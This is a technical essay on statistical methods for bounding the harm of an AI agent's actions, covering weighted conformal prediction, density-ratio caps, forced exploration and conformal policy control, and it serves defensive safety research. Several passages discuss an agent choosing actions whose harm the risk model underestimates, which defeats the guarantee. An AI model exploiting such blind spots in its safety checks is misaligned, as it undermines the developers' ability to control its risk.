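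An agent that writes text or code rarely takes exactly the same action twice, so its developers would have to sort actions into categories, such as reading a file, editing a file and sending a message. The guarantee then holds on average within each category. Within a category, the agent can still prefer actions whose harm the model underestimates, unless the weights account for that preference.

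Categories may also overlap, since one action can both edit a file and affect a production system. When they do, Barber and colleagues compute a margin for each listed category above a minimum size, then apply to a new case the largest margin among its categories. This guarantees coverage within every listed category above that size.

How many groups the list can contain depends on its complexity, measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If this dimension is small compared with the number of calibration cases in the smallest group, the sets can stay close to the best possible size for this kind of method. If the groups can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 points, where n is the number of past cases, the list gives no real advantage over simply demanding stricter marginal coverage.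 With 1,000 past cases, a list of all the groups that a linear rule can separate reaches this limit at 2,001 features.

### What a cap on the density ratio guarantees

A cap on the density ratio gives a guarantee for many policies at once. Suppose that in every context, the deployed policy gives no action more than B times its probability under the reference policy. The failure rate under the deployed policy is

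Σ P(c) × π_dep(a | c) × P(bound fails | c, a),

summed over all contexts and actions. Replacing π_dep with B × π_ref can only increase this sum, and the result is B times the failure rate under the reference policy. If the original bound fails at most a fraction α of the time, it therefore fails at most Bα of the time under the deployed policy.

In the twenty-plan example, the reference policy is uniform and each bound fails 5% of the time, so a cap of 4 limits the failure rate to 20%. An agent can nearly reach this limit by choosing at random among the five plans with the lowest predictions, because the bounds that fail are always those of the plans with the lowest predictions, and more than five of the twenty almost never fail together. The inequality therefore can't be improved much without knowing more about the agent.

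The inequality doesn't require the exact ratios, or a log whose unweighted choices resemble the deployed policy's. It holds even if the agent has used the calibration data to find the model's errors, as long as the cap holds for every possible calibration set. For each set, the deployed policy's failure rate is at most B times the reference policy's, so the same bound holds on average over calibration sets. Exact weighting is much harder for a learning agent, because it requires re-running the agent's policy on histories that never happened. A cap that the developer chooses from the data raises separate questions.

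To restore the 5% rate under a cap of 4, the developer can calibrate the original bound at 1.25%, which takes at least 79 calibration cases. Exact weighting needs almost as many, about 76 when the ratio is 4. However, the weighted margin reflects the policy in use, while the stricter margin must cover the worst policy under the cap.

The cap also yields coverage within groups. Restricting to a group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the reference distribution multiplies the probability of each case in it by at most 1/δ, so the same argument applies with B = 1/δ. Barber and colleagues prove as a lemma that marginal coverage at level 1 − αδ implies coverage at level 1 − α within every group of mass at least δ.

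Their main theorem shows that no other method does much better if the features vary continuously. Let L(1 − α) be the shortest average length of any prediction set with marginal coverage 1 − α, for someone who knows the true distribution. Any distribution-free method that guarantees coverage 1 − α in all groups of mass at least δ must produce sets with an average length of at least

min over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

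Setting c = 1 gives L(1 − αδ), the length for the stricter marginal level. With smaller values of c, the method sometimes returns an empty set and compensates with longer sets the rest of the time. This reduces the average length only a little, because the whole expression is never below (1 − α) × L(1 − αδ). For α = 10% and δ = 1%, the sets must be at least 90% as long on average as the shortest sets with 99.9% marginal coverage. Split conformal prediction at that level needs at least 999 calibration cases to return a finite set.

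The theorem includes groups of contexts, which an agent's policy can't select, so it doesn't prove that protecting against all capped policies must be this demanding. It does show why a list of groups or a known policy is valuable, because without either, the developer has to protect against every group above the minimum size.

### Adding noise to the selection

A cap limits how far the agent can move from a reference policy, while adding noise to the agent's choice limits how much that choice can depend on the data used to compute the bound. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2022) develops this second approach with tools from differential privacy, a field that uses noise to prevent published statistics from revealing individual records.

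They compare the actual selection with a guess by someone who knows the selection method and the distribution of the data, but hasn't seen the data. Write Ŝ(y) for the selection from data y, and Ŝ₀ for the guess. The selection is (η, τ, ν)-stable if some guess exists such that, with probability at least 1 − ν over the data,

P(Ŝ(y) is in O) ≤ e^η × P(Ŝ₀ is in O) + τ for every set O of possible selections.

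At η = 0 and τ = ν = 0, the selection can't depend on the data. Larger values of η allow more dependence. Since the guess is independent of the data, an interval that is valid for each fixed option is also valid for the guessed option. This leads to the theorem that if each option's interval fails with probability at most δe^(−η), the interval for the selected option fails with probability at most δ + τ + ν. With τ = ν = 0, this is the inequality for a capped ratio with B = e^η, with the guess replacing the reference policy.

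Zrnic and Jordan work this out for choosing the largest of n measurements, and reversing the signs gives the choice of the lowest predicted harm. Suppose each measurement y_i equals a true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and selects the option with the largest noisy value. The noise has scale 2z(1 − αδ/2n)/η, where z(q) is the q-quantile of the standard normal distribution and δ is now a user-chosen number between 0 and 1. The interval

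y_i ± z(1 − α(1 − δ)e^(−η)/2)

then contains the selected option's true value with probability at least 1 − α.

For twenty options, α = 5%, δ = 0.5 and η = 1, this gives a half-width of 2.60, compared with 1.96 for an interval that ignores selection and 2.82 for the best noise-free correction the paper considers. But the added noise has a standard deviation about nine times that of the measurement errors, so the agent chooses almost at random unless the options differ enormously. The paper's sufficient condition for a 90% chance of picking the same option as without noise is that the best measurement leads the next by about 59 standard deviations.

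With less noise, the advantage soon disappears. At δ = 0.5 with twenty options, the noisy interval becomes wider than the noise-free one once η exceeds about 1.7, where the noise standard deviation is still 5.5. Noise looks better when the agent has many options. With a thousand options, the noise-free half-width rises to 3.89, while the noisy half-width stays at 2.60 but requires a noise standard deviation of about 12. That much noise may be worthwhile if a few options are far better than the rest, but an agent choosing among many similar plans would lose most of the benefit of its predictions.

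Repeated choices weaken the protection. If each of k choices is η-stable whatever the earlier choices were, the sequence is kη-stable. A hundred choices at η = 0.1 have a total η of 10, which multiplies the failure rate by up to 22,000. Zrnic and Jordan also prove a total of ½kη² + η√(2k ln(1/δ)) for their multistep selection algorithms. For the same hundred choices with δ = 1%, this total is about 3.5, which multiplies the failure rate by up to 34 and adds at most two percentage points of error. Later computations that use only the noisy selections don't increase the total.

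Under slightly different conditions, stability also gives a guarantee conditional on the selection made. This guarantee applies when the data fall in a set with probability at least 1 − ν, but nobody can check whether they do, because the set depends on the unknown distribution. When the selection is an action, the guarantee is still close to coverage within each action.

However, this argument assumes an interval that already holds for each fixed action. Pooled conformal calibration doesn't provide one, since it may give perfect coverage for action A and none for action B. Randomizing the choice can keep an agent from exploiting the errors that a per-action guarantee allows, but it cannot turn an average guarantee into a per-action one.

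### Redrawing the agent's actions

Adaptive clinical trials have a similar selection problem, and the experimenters know the treatment probabilities. Freidling, Zhao and Gao (2024), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, consider a trial that first treats patients with high and low genetic risk, then recruits more patients from the group that seems to benefit more. At the end, the experimenters test whether the drug works in the selected group. The first-stage results for that group probably overstate the drug's benefit, because the experimenters chose the group based on those results.

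An ordinary randomization test starts from the hypothesis that the drug has no effect on anyone. Each patient's outcome would then have been the same under either treatment, so the experimenters can redraw the assignments on paper and calculate what the trial would have shown. If few redraws produce a benefit as large as the real one, the hypothesis is doubtful. The selective version keeps only redraws that would have led to the same selection. Its p-value is the total probability of the kept redraws with a result at least as extreme as the real one, divided by the total probability of all kept redraws.

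Redrawing the treatments resembles the swaps of Jin and Ren, which also re-run the selection and keep the arrangements that leave it unchanged. It requires known assignment probabilities instead of the exchangeability needed to swap cases. The test of Freidling and colleagues needs no model of the outcomes, and the patients don't have to be independent or come from one distribution. The test keeps its false positive rate below α given each possible selection, so a known random choice is enough for a selection-conditional statement even in a changing population.

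The researchers simulated a trial with 100 patients in the first stage, 40 in the second and no true effect. Confidence intervals that ignored the selection covered the truth 85.8% of the time instead of the nominal 90%, and fell short by more than ten points when the trial had selected a single group. The selective method reached 90%, as did a test that discarded the first stage, but that test usually had less power. On 1,000 hypothetical trials built from real blood pressure data, in which the selected group was patients aged 80 or over, the selective test detected an effect in 56.6% of trials at the 10% level, compared with 30.2% for the test that used only the second stage.

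For an agent, such a test could show whether choosing one type of action over another affected the harm in past cases. It would not bound the harm of the next action, because its conclusions apply only to the cases already in the experiment. The confidence intervals also assume that the effect is the same for every case in the group. An interval may consist of several separate pieces, because very few redraws can lead to the same selection under extreme hypotheses.

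The method also requires a record of all the information through which earlier assignments influenced later recruitment. In a trial, experimenters can ensure this by showing recruiters only a short summary, such as which group did better. An agent's earlier actions may shape its later contexts in far more detail, and the analysis has to hold all of that influence fixed. Freidling and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a trial that selects an exact cut-off on a continuous risk score. The original first-stage assignment may be the only one that leads to that cut-off, and the selective test then has no more information than the second stage alone.

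## What does forced exploration buy, and at what cost?

Forced exploration bounds the density ratio of every later policy, including those nobody has designed yet. Suppose an agent has K permitted actions. At each decision, with probability ε, a random number generator overrides the agent and picks one of the K actions uniformly. Every action then has probability at least ε/K. No deployed policy can give an action a probability above 1, so no density ratio can exceed K/ε.

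With K = 20 and ε = 0.1, the floor is 0.5% and the ceiling is 200. By the earlier rule for the sample size, 90% coverage takes about 1,800 calibration cases in the worst case, where the deployed policy always takes an action that the reference policy took only when forced. Those 1,800 cases would contain about nine instances of that action. Because the number of instances varies by chance, a developer who wants a 90% chance of a finite margin needs about 2,600 cases. A deployed policy closer to the reference policy needs far fewer.

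Forced exploration makes the agent depart from its preferred action in up to 9.5% of its decisions. More exploration lowers the ceiling, but never below K, which it reaches when the agent always chooses uniformly. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that K is the best possible ceiling for someone who doesn't know the later policy. They add that operators of systems that make one decision per user often include a little uniform exploration to keep their logs useful.

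### Tasks with many steps

A ratio of 200 is manageable for a single decision, but ratios multiply over the steps of an episode. Three such steps allow a ratio of 8 million, and 90% coverage could then take 72 million logged episodes. The same problem affects estimates of a policy's average reward. Jiang and Xie show that if each step's ratio is at most C, the standard guarantee for weighted estimates requires a number of episodes that grows as C^H, where H is the number of steps. Researchers call this the curse of horizon. It disappears if C is close enough to 1, since a ratio of 1.1 at each of ten steps multiplies to only 2.6, but then the deployed policy can hardly differ from the reference policy.

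Multiplying the ratios can waste much of the information in a log. Jiang and Xie give the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions in an environment that never changes. If the reference policy chooses at random for twenty steps and the deployed policy always takes the first action, the episode's ratio can reach 2^20, or about a million. A log of 1,000 episodes will almost certainly contain no episode in which the agent always took the first action. Yet the log contains about 10,000 uses of that action, which is plenty to estimate its average reward.

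This works because the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. Estimators that use this property need the log to cover the states and actions that the deployed policy visits, but not its complete sequences of actions. One kind estimates the total future reward from each state and action by adding the reward at the next step to the estimated value of the state that follows. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies visit a state. However, that ratio depends on how the environment moves between states, so it has to be estimated. The developer therefore loses the main advantage of known action probabilities, which was that the environment's transition probabilities canceled out.

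With enough structure, the data needed no longer grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learning a nearly optimal policy takes data in proportion to the number of states and the cube of the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. For large state spaces, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves a bound that grows as H^7, where H is the number of steps. It assumes that future rewards are linear in a set of features and that the log covers what other policies would do. Doubling H multiplies this bound by 128, whereas exponential growth would square it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that without such assumptions, exponential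 growth is unavoidable in general when the state space is large. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill's *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) also found that over a fixed number of steps, estimators that use states don't always have a lower variance than the plain product. All of these results concern average rewards, so they don't supply a prediction set for the harm of an episode.

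A high floor doesn't guarantee useful data, even when there are only two hidden states. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) describes an agent moving along a corridor with two identical-looking lanes. At each step, the agent can continue or pass through one of two gates, each of which puts it in a particular lane. The analyst knows that the real environment is one of two, which differ only in which lane the agent enters if it continues at the first step. The final reward depends on the agent's lane at the end. The deployed policy always continues, so its average reward depends entirely on that first transition.

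The reference policy in this example gives every action a probability of at least 1/6. But once the agent passes through a gate, the rest of the episode gives no information about the first transition, so only episodes in which it passes through no gate are informative. These make up a fraction (1/3)(2/3)^(H−2) of all episodes. The best possible estimator needs 43 logged episodes to identify the environment with 90% reliability at H = 4, and 143,982 at H = 24. Seven new episodes from the deployed policy would be enough at any episode length.

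Jajoo built this as a worst case, and it doesn't show that ordinary tasks are as difficult. Still, an agent's actions can easily erase evidence this way. For example, if an agent often restores files from a backup, its log may contain little evidence about the long-term effects of its edits.

### Choosing the list of actions

The ceiling K/ε requires a finite list of actions. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) can write about 10^47 ten-token texts. Spreading ε = 0.1 evenly over them would give each text a probability of about 10^−48, and nearly all the forced choices would be gibberish. The designer therefore has to choose a short list, such as twenty tools the agent can call.

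Another option is to let the model write twenty candidate plans and force exploration among those. The candidates become part of the context, so the floor applies only to the choice among them. If a later model writes different candidates, the contexts change, and the density ratio for the final choice doesn't correct for this change.

The designer could also group actions into categories and weight each case by the ratio of its category's probabilities under the two policies. With three categories and ε = 0.1, the ceiling on the weights would be only 30. But this is correct only if the choice within a category doesn't affect the outcome, or if both policies make that choice the same way. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, Taufiq (2024) notes that an estimator by Saito and Joachims, which weights by a simplified description of the action,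 needs an assumption about this description that does not hold in general.

Jiang and Xie observe that the ratio can stay small even with infinitely many actions if both policies are random and similar enough, so a long list of actions is not a problem in itself. A uniform floor is useful when nobody knows what the later policy will prefer, but this is also when a long list is the greatest drawback.

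### Overlap in rich contexts

Without forced exploration, it is a strong assumption that an agent's logs satisfy strict overlap. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows why, using records of people who did or did not receive a treatment, where no experimenter set the probabilities. If everyone's probability of treatment lies between η and 1 − η, then no classifier can predict who was treated with an accuracy above 1 − η, however many features it uses.

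The treated and untreated groups must also have similar features. Suppose that the groups are equally large, η is 5%, and the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The groups' means can then differ by at most 0.41 on average across 100 features, and by at most 0.04 across 10,000. If the features are strongly correlated, the groups can differ more. But even with a single feature, if it is normally distributed in each group, strict overlap requires the two distributions to be identical.

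Even when an agent's context contains thousands of words, a single line, such as an error message, may determine what a competent agent does next. A classifier could then predict the action almost perfectly, so strict overlap would fail. Leaving details out of the logged context would make the actions look less predictable, but the analysis has to include any details that affect both the action and the outcome.

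Forced exploration avoids this problem because it makes strict overlap true by design, as D'Amour and colleagues note a randomized trial does. It restricts the agent's behavior instead, since the agent must sometimes take another action even when only one makes sense.

A developer could instead explore only in contexts where several actions are reasonable, and limit the guarantee to those contexts. Statisticians call this trimming. D'Amour and colleagues prove that, for two actions, the share of contexts in which both have a probability of at least η is no more than the error rate of the best classifier for predicting the action from the context, divided by η. If a classifier can predict the agent's action with 99% accuracy and η is 5%, the trimmed guarantee can cover at most 20% of contexts.

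### Actions missing from the log

Developers may also exclude certain actions on purpose. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies what happens when a later policy takes actions that the reference policy never took. The usual weighted estimate of average reward adds up the logged rewards, each multiplied by its density ratio. A missing action adds nothing to this sum, which is equivalent to assuming its reward is zero. Collecting more data with the same reference policy cannot correct this error.

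This is especially dangerous when rewards measure harm, because zero then means no harm. In an example from the paper, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes missing actions 60% of the time, a learning algorithm may choose it over the good one even with infinite data. The researchers also saw this problem in an experiment, where the ordinary weighted method performed much worse after they shifted all rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0.

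Weighted conformal prediction fails more safely. If the deployed policy takes an action that the reference policy excluded, the new case has an infinite density ratio, so the method returns an infinite margin. The guarantee still holds among decisions in which the deployed policy takes an action that the reference policy could also have taken, because the method depends only on the relative sizes of the weights.

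Sachdeva and colleagues also show how to estimate how often the deployed policy takes unsupported actions. The expected average of the logged density ratios equals 1 minus the probability of such an action, so an average of 0.7 suggests that about 30% of the deployed policy's choices are unsupported. This check needs only the logged contexts and probabilities and the deployed policy, but it can be noisy. With 1,800 cases and a ceiling of 200 on the ratios, the standard error of the average can be as large as 0.33.

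The paper compares three remedies. The first forbids all unsupported actions. The second fills in the missing rewards, either with the worst possible value or with a model's prediction. The third allows unsupported actions but limits their total probability to κ. With this limit, a harm bound that fails at a rate of α on supported actions has an overall failure rate below α + κ, even if it fails on every unsupported action.

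On simulated logs from an image-classification data set and a credit-card fraud data set, limiting the probability worked well, as did one of the methods that use a model's predictions. That method got worse when the researchers hid features from the model, while limiting the probability worked as well as before. Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best ones. But these experiments measured average performance, and a developer worried about rare disasters may still prefer to forbid unsupported actions.

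### The cost of exploring dangerous actions

Sachdeva and colleagues expect that, in practice, the actions missing from a log are mostly bad ones, because operators want to spare their users. A uniform floor applies to bad actions too. If one of the twenty actions is to delete a database, the agent does so with a probability of at least 0.5% per decision. The probability of at least one deletion passes 50% by the 139th decision, and over 1,000 decisions it is at least 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%.

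Lowering the floor spreads the deletions over more decisions but doesn't resolve the conflict, because a 90% bound for an action always needs at least nine observed outcomes of that action. To keep the probability of a deletion below 1% over 1,000 decisions, the floor would have to be about 0.001%. The ceiling on the ratio would then be 100,000, and 90% coverage for a policy that always deletes the database would take about 900,000 cases. The agent would delete about nine databases in those cases, the same number as with the higher floor.

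The developer can remove the action from the list in both the reference and deployed policies. This protects people, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the action's harm. The protection comes from the ban, so the developer must enforce it and know in advance which actions are dangerous. Knowing this is difficult because danger often depends on the context. The same delete command may be harmless on a temporary file but disastrous in another folder.

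The weighting theorem requires known probabilities but not equal floors, so a developer can set a high floor for actions that are easy to undo, a lower one for harmful mistakes, and zero for disasters. The guarantee is then most informative about the easily undone actions, which matter least. Exploring in a simulation would avoid real harm, but the correction requires the simulated environment to respond as the real one does. Jiang and Xie point out that this is hardest when the environment includes people, whose reactions are difficult to simulate.

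### Exploration that shrinks over time

As an agent learns which actions work, it learns less from random choices, so designers often reduce exploration over time. The opening example in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows how this affects statistical inference. An experiment assigns two equally good treatments with equal probability. Halfway through, it starts assigning the treatment with the better results so far 90% of the time. Each treatment's sample mean then underestimates its true mean on average, because a treatment whose early results are low by chance gets fewer later cases to correct the error than one whose early results are high by chance.

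Dividing each outcome by its assignment probability removes this bias. But the estimate doesn't follow a normal distribution, even in large samples, so the usual confidence intervals are unreliable. Hadad and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to observations from periods when the treatment was unlikely. Their intervals become valid as the sample grows if the treatment's probability at step t is at least C/t^b, for some positive C and some b below 1.

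This condition lets exploration become very rare. In their simulations with three treatments, the floor was (1/3)t^(−0.7), which falls to about 0.01% after 100,000 steps. When one treatment was clearly inferior, the algorithm assigned it about fifty times, and the intervals still had roughly the right coverage. If the floor fell much faster, for example as 1/t², an inferior treatment might get only a few cases however long the experiment ran, and no method could then estimate its value precisely.

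Keeping every action's probability above a fixed minimum isn't always enough either. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) proves this for algorithms that update their probabilities after each batch of cases. When two actions are equally good, the ordinary comparison of their averages doesn't approach a normal distribution, even with the minimum in place. The algorithm favors whichever action happens to do better early on, so the probabilities never settle on predictable values. Nearly equal actions cause a similar problem in finite samples, and an agent that chooses among similar plans would often face it.

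Zhang and colleagues solve this by comparing the actions within each batch, standardizing each comparison and then combining them. This works even if the general level of rewards changes between batches, as long as the difference between the actions stays the same. In simulations with batches of 25, their method controlled false positives better than that of Hadad and colleagues in samples of up to about 300. From about 500, Hadad and colleagues' method was also reliable and slightly more likely to detect a real difference. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) constructed large-sample intervals for how much a policy improves on a randomized baseline. Measuring this improvement, instead of the policy's value alone, helped stabilize the variance.

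These intervals are approximate and describe average outcomes. The exact methods of Nair and Janson need no floor on exploration. As exploration shrinks, they remain valid but tend to give wider sets, whereas an approximate method may stop being valid.

A language model can also lose its randomness without anyone planning it. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earned high rewards, which lowers the probability of other outputs. Researchers measure the remaining randomness by the entropy of the output distribution and call a severe loss entropy collapse. They often counter it by rewarding the model for keeping its entropy high.

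But high entropy doesn't guarantee overlap. A policy that chooses uniformly among nineteen of twenty actions has 98% of the maximum entropy but never takes the twentieth. A policy that takes one action 90.5% of the time and each of the others 0.5% of the time has only 20% of the maximum, yet it satisfies the floor from the first example. Developers who need the floor should therefore apply it after training, in the code that makes the final choice. That code should draw its own random numbers, since language models don't randomize reliably when asked.

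## How does limiting divergence from a safe policy bound the risk?

Forced exploration keeps density ratios low by changing the reference policy. A developer can also keep them low by restricting the deployed policy. If no action's probability grows by more than a fixed factor relative to the reference policy, the failure rate can't grow by more than that factor, but the developer still has to choose the factor. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the limit from data. They start with a reference policy whose risk is acceptable and an optimized policy whose risk is unknown, and use the log to decide how far the agent may move toward the optimized policy. Risk here means the expected loss, which for a simple harm is the probability that it occurs, and α is the highest acceptable risk.

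### Why choosing a policy by its estimated risk is biased

Suppose an agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes harm 30% of the time. The developer knows neither fact. The reference policy takes B 1% of the time and has a risk of 0.3%. The optimized policy takes B 90% of the time and has a risk of 27%. If the developer accepts a risk of 10%, the ideal policy takes B one third of the time.

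The log contains 1,000 choices by the reference policy, and ten of them are B. If a policy takes B with probability p, its estimated risk after weighting by the density ratio is p times the share of harmful outcomes among those ten cases. This estimate is correct on average for every p. The developer might therefore estimate the risk of every policy and pick the largest p, up to 90%, whose estimated risk is at most 10%.

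If three of the ten cases were harmful, p is 1/3 and the true risk is 10%. With two harmful cases, p rises to 1/2 and the risk to 15%. With one or none, the developer deploys the optimized policy, and the risk is 27%. Logs with more than three harmful cases don't lower the risk enough to offset these increases. Four harmful cases, for example, lower it only to 7.5%. The average risk over all logs with ten cases of B is 12.5%.

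The developer favors policies whose risk appears lower in the log than it is, just as the agent with twenty plans favored plans whose harm the model underestimated. Prinster and colleagues relate this to the "optimizer's curse" in decision theory, where the option with the best estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too good, even if each estimate is unbiased.

### The clipped policy

Conformal policy control reduces the choice of policy to a single number, β. In each context c, the clipped policy gives action a a probability proportional to

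min(π_opt(a | c), β × π_ref(a | c)),

where π_opt is the optimized policy and π_ref the reference policy. An action keeps its optimized probability unless that exceeds β times its reference probability. The results add up to some number ψ, usually below 1, so the policy divides them all by ψ. If β is no larger than the smallest ratio between the two policies, the clip applies to every action and the division restores the reference policy. If β is very large, the clip applies to none and the result is the optimized policy.

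The cap on the density ratio is β/ψ, not β. With β = 5 in the example, A keeps its optimized probability of 0.1 and B gets 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. These add up to ψ = 0.15, so the clipped policy takes A two thirds of the time and B one third, which makes B 33 times as likely as under the reference policy. To hold B to five times its reference probability, β would have to be about 0.53. Because ψ can differ between contexts, the same β permits larger increases where the two policies overlap less.

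The calibration accounts for this because it uses the probabilities after division. But a developer who mistook β for the cap would conclude from the earlier inequality that the risk at β = 5 is at most 1.5%, when it is 10%.

An agent that writes text or designs proteins has too many possible outputs to compute ψ exactly, but it can still sample from the clipped policy by rejection sampling. It draws a proposal from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability min(1, β × π_ref/π_opt), and draws again if it rejects. At β = 5, the example agent accepts every proposal of A and 5.6% of its proposals of B, so it draws about seven proposals per action. When β is below 1, drawing proposals from the reference policy takes fewer attempts. The agent carries out only the proposal it accepts, so rejected proposals use computation but do no harm.

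The true cap would be close to β if the agent, after one rejection, drew its action from the reference policy instead of trying again. No density ratio could then exceed β + 1, and B's probability at β = 5 would be 5.85%. However, Prinster and colleagues do not calibrate this policy.

### How the log sets β

The procedure starts at the smallest β, where the clipped policy is the reference policy, and raises it in steps. At each step it computes the density ratio w_i of every logged case under the clipped policy and checks whether

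(Σ w_i × loss_i + w_max × M) / (Σ w_i + w_max) ≤ α.

M is the largest possible loss, and w_max is the largest density ratio the new case could have. The procedure stops at the first β that fails the check and returns the last β that passed.

The terms with w_max are the conservative part. Earlier methods calibrate after the agent has chosen its action, when the new case's density ratio is known and only its outcome is uncertain. Here the developer calibrates before choosing the agent's policy, so the procedure assumes the highest possible weight as well as the largest possible loss.

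In the example, each logged case of B has a weight of 100p, and each case of A has a weight of about 1 − p. The logged weights always sum to 1,000. If three of the B cases were harmful, the check is 400p/(1,000 + 100p) ≤ 10%. The largest p that passes is 25.6%, which corresponds to β ≈ 3.4 and a true risk of 7.7%. Over all logs with ten cases of B, the average risk is 9.1% with this check, compared with 12.5% for the naive choice.

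### When the risk doesn't rise steadily

The search has to begin at the cautious end because the risk may rise and fall as β grows. Consider an agent with three actions, D, E and F. The reference policy takes D 90% of the time, E 9% and F 1%, while the optimized policy takes D 1%, E 9% and F 90%. Only E can cause harm, and it does so half the time, so both policies have a risk of 4.5%. At β = 1, clipping leaves E at 0.09 but reduces D and F to 0.01 each. Dividing by the total, so that the probabilities sum to 1, raises E to 82%. This intermediate policy has a risk of 41%, about nine times that of either original policy.

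With a limit of 10%, the search in this example stops at β ≈ 0.03, where the agent takes F only about 2% of the time. It never reaches the optimized policy, even though that policy is safe. A search that started at the aggressive end would have accepted it at once. But with little data, an aggressive policy may pass the check by luck, and a search that must pass at every smaller β can't jump straight to it.

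The search direction is also the main change Prinster and colleagues make to an older method, conformal risk control. That method tunes a setting, such as the size of a prediction set, and its guarantee assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. Many losses violate this assumption. For example, if a language model's answer contains ten claims, two of them false, a stricter confidence threshold that removes five true claims raises the false share from 20% to 40%.

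The generalized version picks the most aggressive setting for which the adjusted average loss is acceptable at that setting and every safer one. This alone doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within the target α. The paper gives an example with three cases in which calibrating on any two selects the setting where the third has its largest loss, making the risk 50% higher than the target. The generalized guarantee is therefore that the risk is at most α + Kε, where K limits how fast the loss can change with the setting and ε measures how much the chosen setting changes when one calibration case is replaced by another.

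The researchers tested this version on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model, using its answers to medical questions. GPT-4o split the answers into single claims, and the method removed those with low confidence scores. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of kept claims that were false was at or below every target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives. One replaces each loss with a steadily changing upper bound, and the other provides a high-probability guarantee. The test filtered a fixed model's outputs and didn't involve a change of policy.

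### What the theorem requires

For a clipped policy with β chosen by the search, Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, M − α) × ε.

Here ε is the expected relative change in β when one case replaces another in the calibration data. With α = 10% and M = 1, ε = 3% adds at most 2.7 percentage points to the bound.

The proof treats the cases as known and their order as unknown, as in weighted conformal prediction. If β were the same whichever case came last, the new case's expected loss would be the weighted average of all the losses, and the check would keep this average below α. But β depends on the log, which would have been slightly different if another case had come last, so β might have been different too. The term with ε accounts for this dependence, so the procedure limits the selection bias without removing it completely.

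In the two-action example, a fourth harmful case among the ten would have lowered β from 3.4 to 2.6. Most replacements swap one harmless case of A for another and leave β unchanged. A log where the result depends on a few cases will have a larger ε than one with many cases of every important action.

The proof also needs small changes in β to have small effects on the policy, which clipping ensures. Doubling β at most doubles each clipped value and their sum ψ, so no action's probability can more than double or fall by more than half. For example, raising β from 5 to 10 raises B's probability from one third to one half. This condition concerns only the agent's own probabilities, which the developer can compute, whereas the corresponding condition in generalized conformal risk control concerns the loss, which depends on an unknown environment.

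The theorem also assumes that the reference policy's true risk is at most α, which the developer has to know from experience or a separate test. Losses must lie between 0 and M. The optimized policy must learn from data outside the calibration set, and contexts and the environment response must stay the same.

The policies must also give positive probability to the same actions. If the optimized policy has dropped an action that the reference policy takes, the developer can mix in a small share of the reference policy. If the reference policy never takes an action, clipping removes that action at every β, because β times zero is zero.

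Finally, the theorem assumes that some β always passes the check. Strictly, this is false whenever harms are independent and have a positive probability, because every case in a log could happen to be harmful. When no β passes, the procedure falls back on the reference policy, and the developer can see from the log whether this has happened. This is most likely when the reference policy's own risk is close to α, because the check adds a worst-case loss even at the smallest β.

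A developer who wants to keep the risk at or below α could set a lower target to allow for the stability term. Prinster and colleagues prove that this works for generalized conformal risk control when K is known, and remark that an analogous result would hold for policies.

### The guarantee is an average

The theorem bounds an average over contexts, actions and calibration logs. In the two-action example, the developer's choice of β can only limit how often the agent takes B, which is still harmful 30% of the time when taken.

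The guarantee is also an average over logs, and the true risk varies widely among them. Of the logs with ten cases of B, 38% contain at most two harmful ones and lead to a policy whose true risk exceeds 10%. About 3% contain no harmful ones, and the procedure then accepts the optimized policy, whose risk is 27%. The guarantee still holds on average because other logs lead to overly cautious policies. But a developer who calibrates once and deploys the result for a year gets the policy from only one log.

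Prinster and colleagues contrast their method with Seldonian algorithms, which return a policy only if the data show, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that it meets the constraint. Seldonian algorithms protect better against data that are unrepresentative by chance, but they need stronger evidence. Clipping can also make another developer's unsafe policy safe, which a Seldonian algorithm can't do.

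### What the researchers ran

The theorem holds for exact weights. Computing them requires both summing over all orderings of the cases and finding the largest weight that any possible new case could have. Prinster and colleagues say that neither is practical, so their experiments use approximations. They treat all past policies as one mixture and divide the clipped policy's probability by the mixture's, which takes time proportional to the number of cases. They estimate the largest weight by the maximum in a sample.

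No theorem in the paper covers these approximations. The sampled maximum is the more worrying of the two, because it can miss a rare action with a very high density ratio and make the check too lenient. In the first round, when all the data come from the reference policy, the developer could replace the sampled maximum with the upper bound β/ψ and would only have to estimate ψ.

One experiment tested the procedure on active learning, using data sets on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The learner favored records its model was most uncertain about. To make this risky, the researchers labeled records as infeasible if they departed from the main pattern in the data. With α = 20%, the procedure kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without control.

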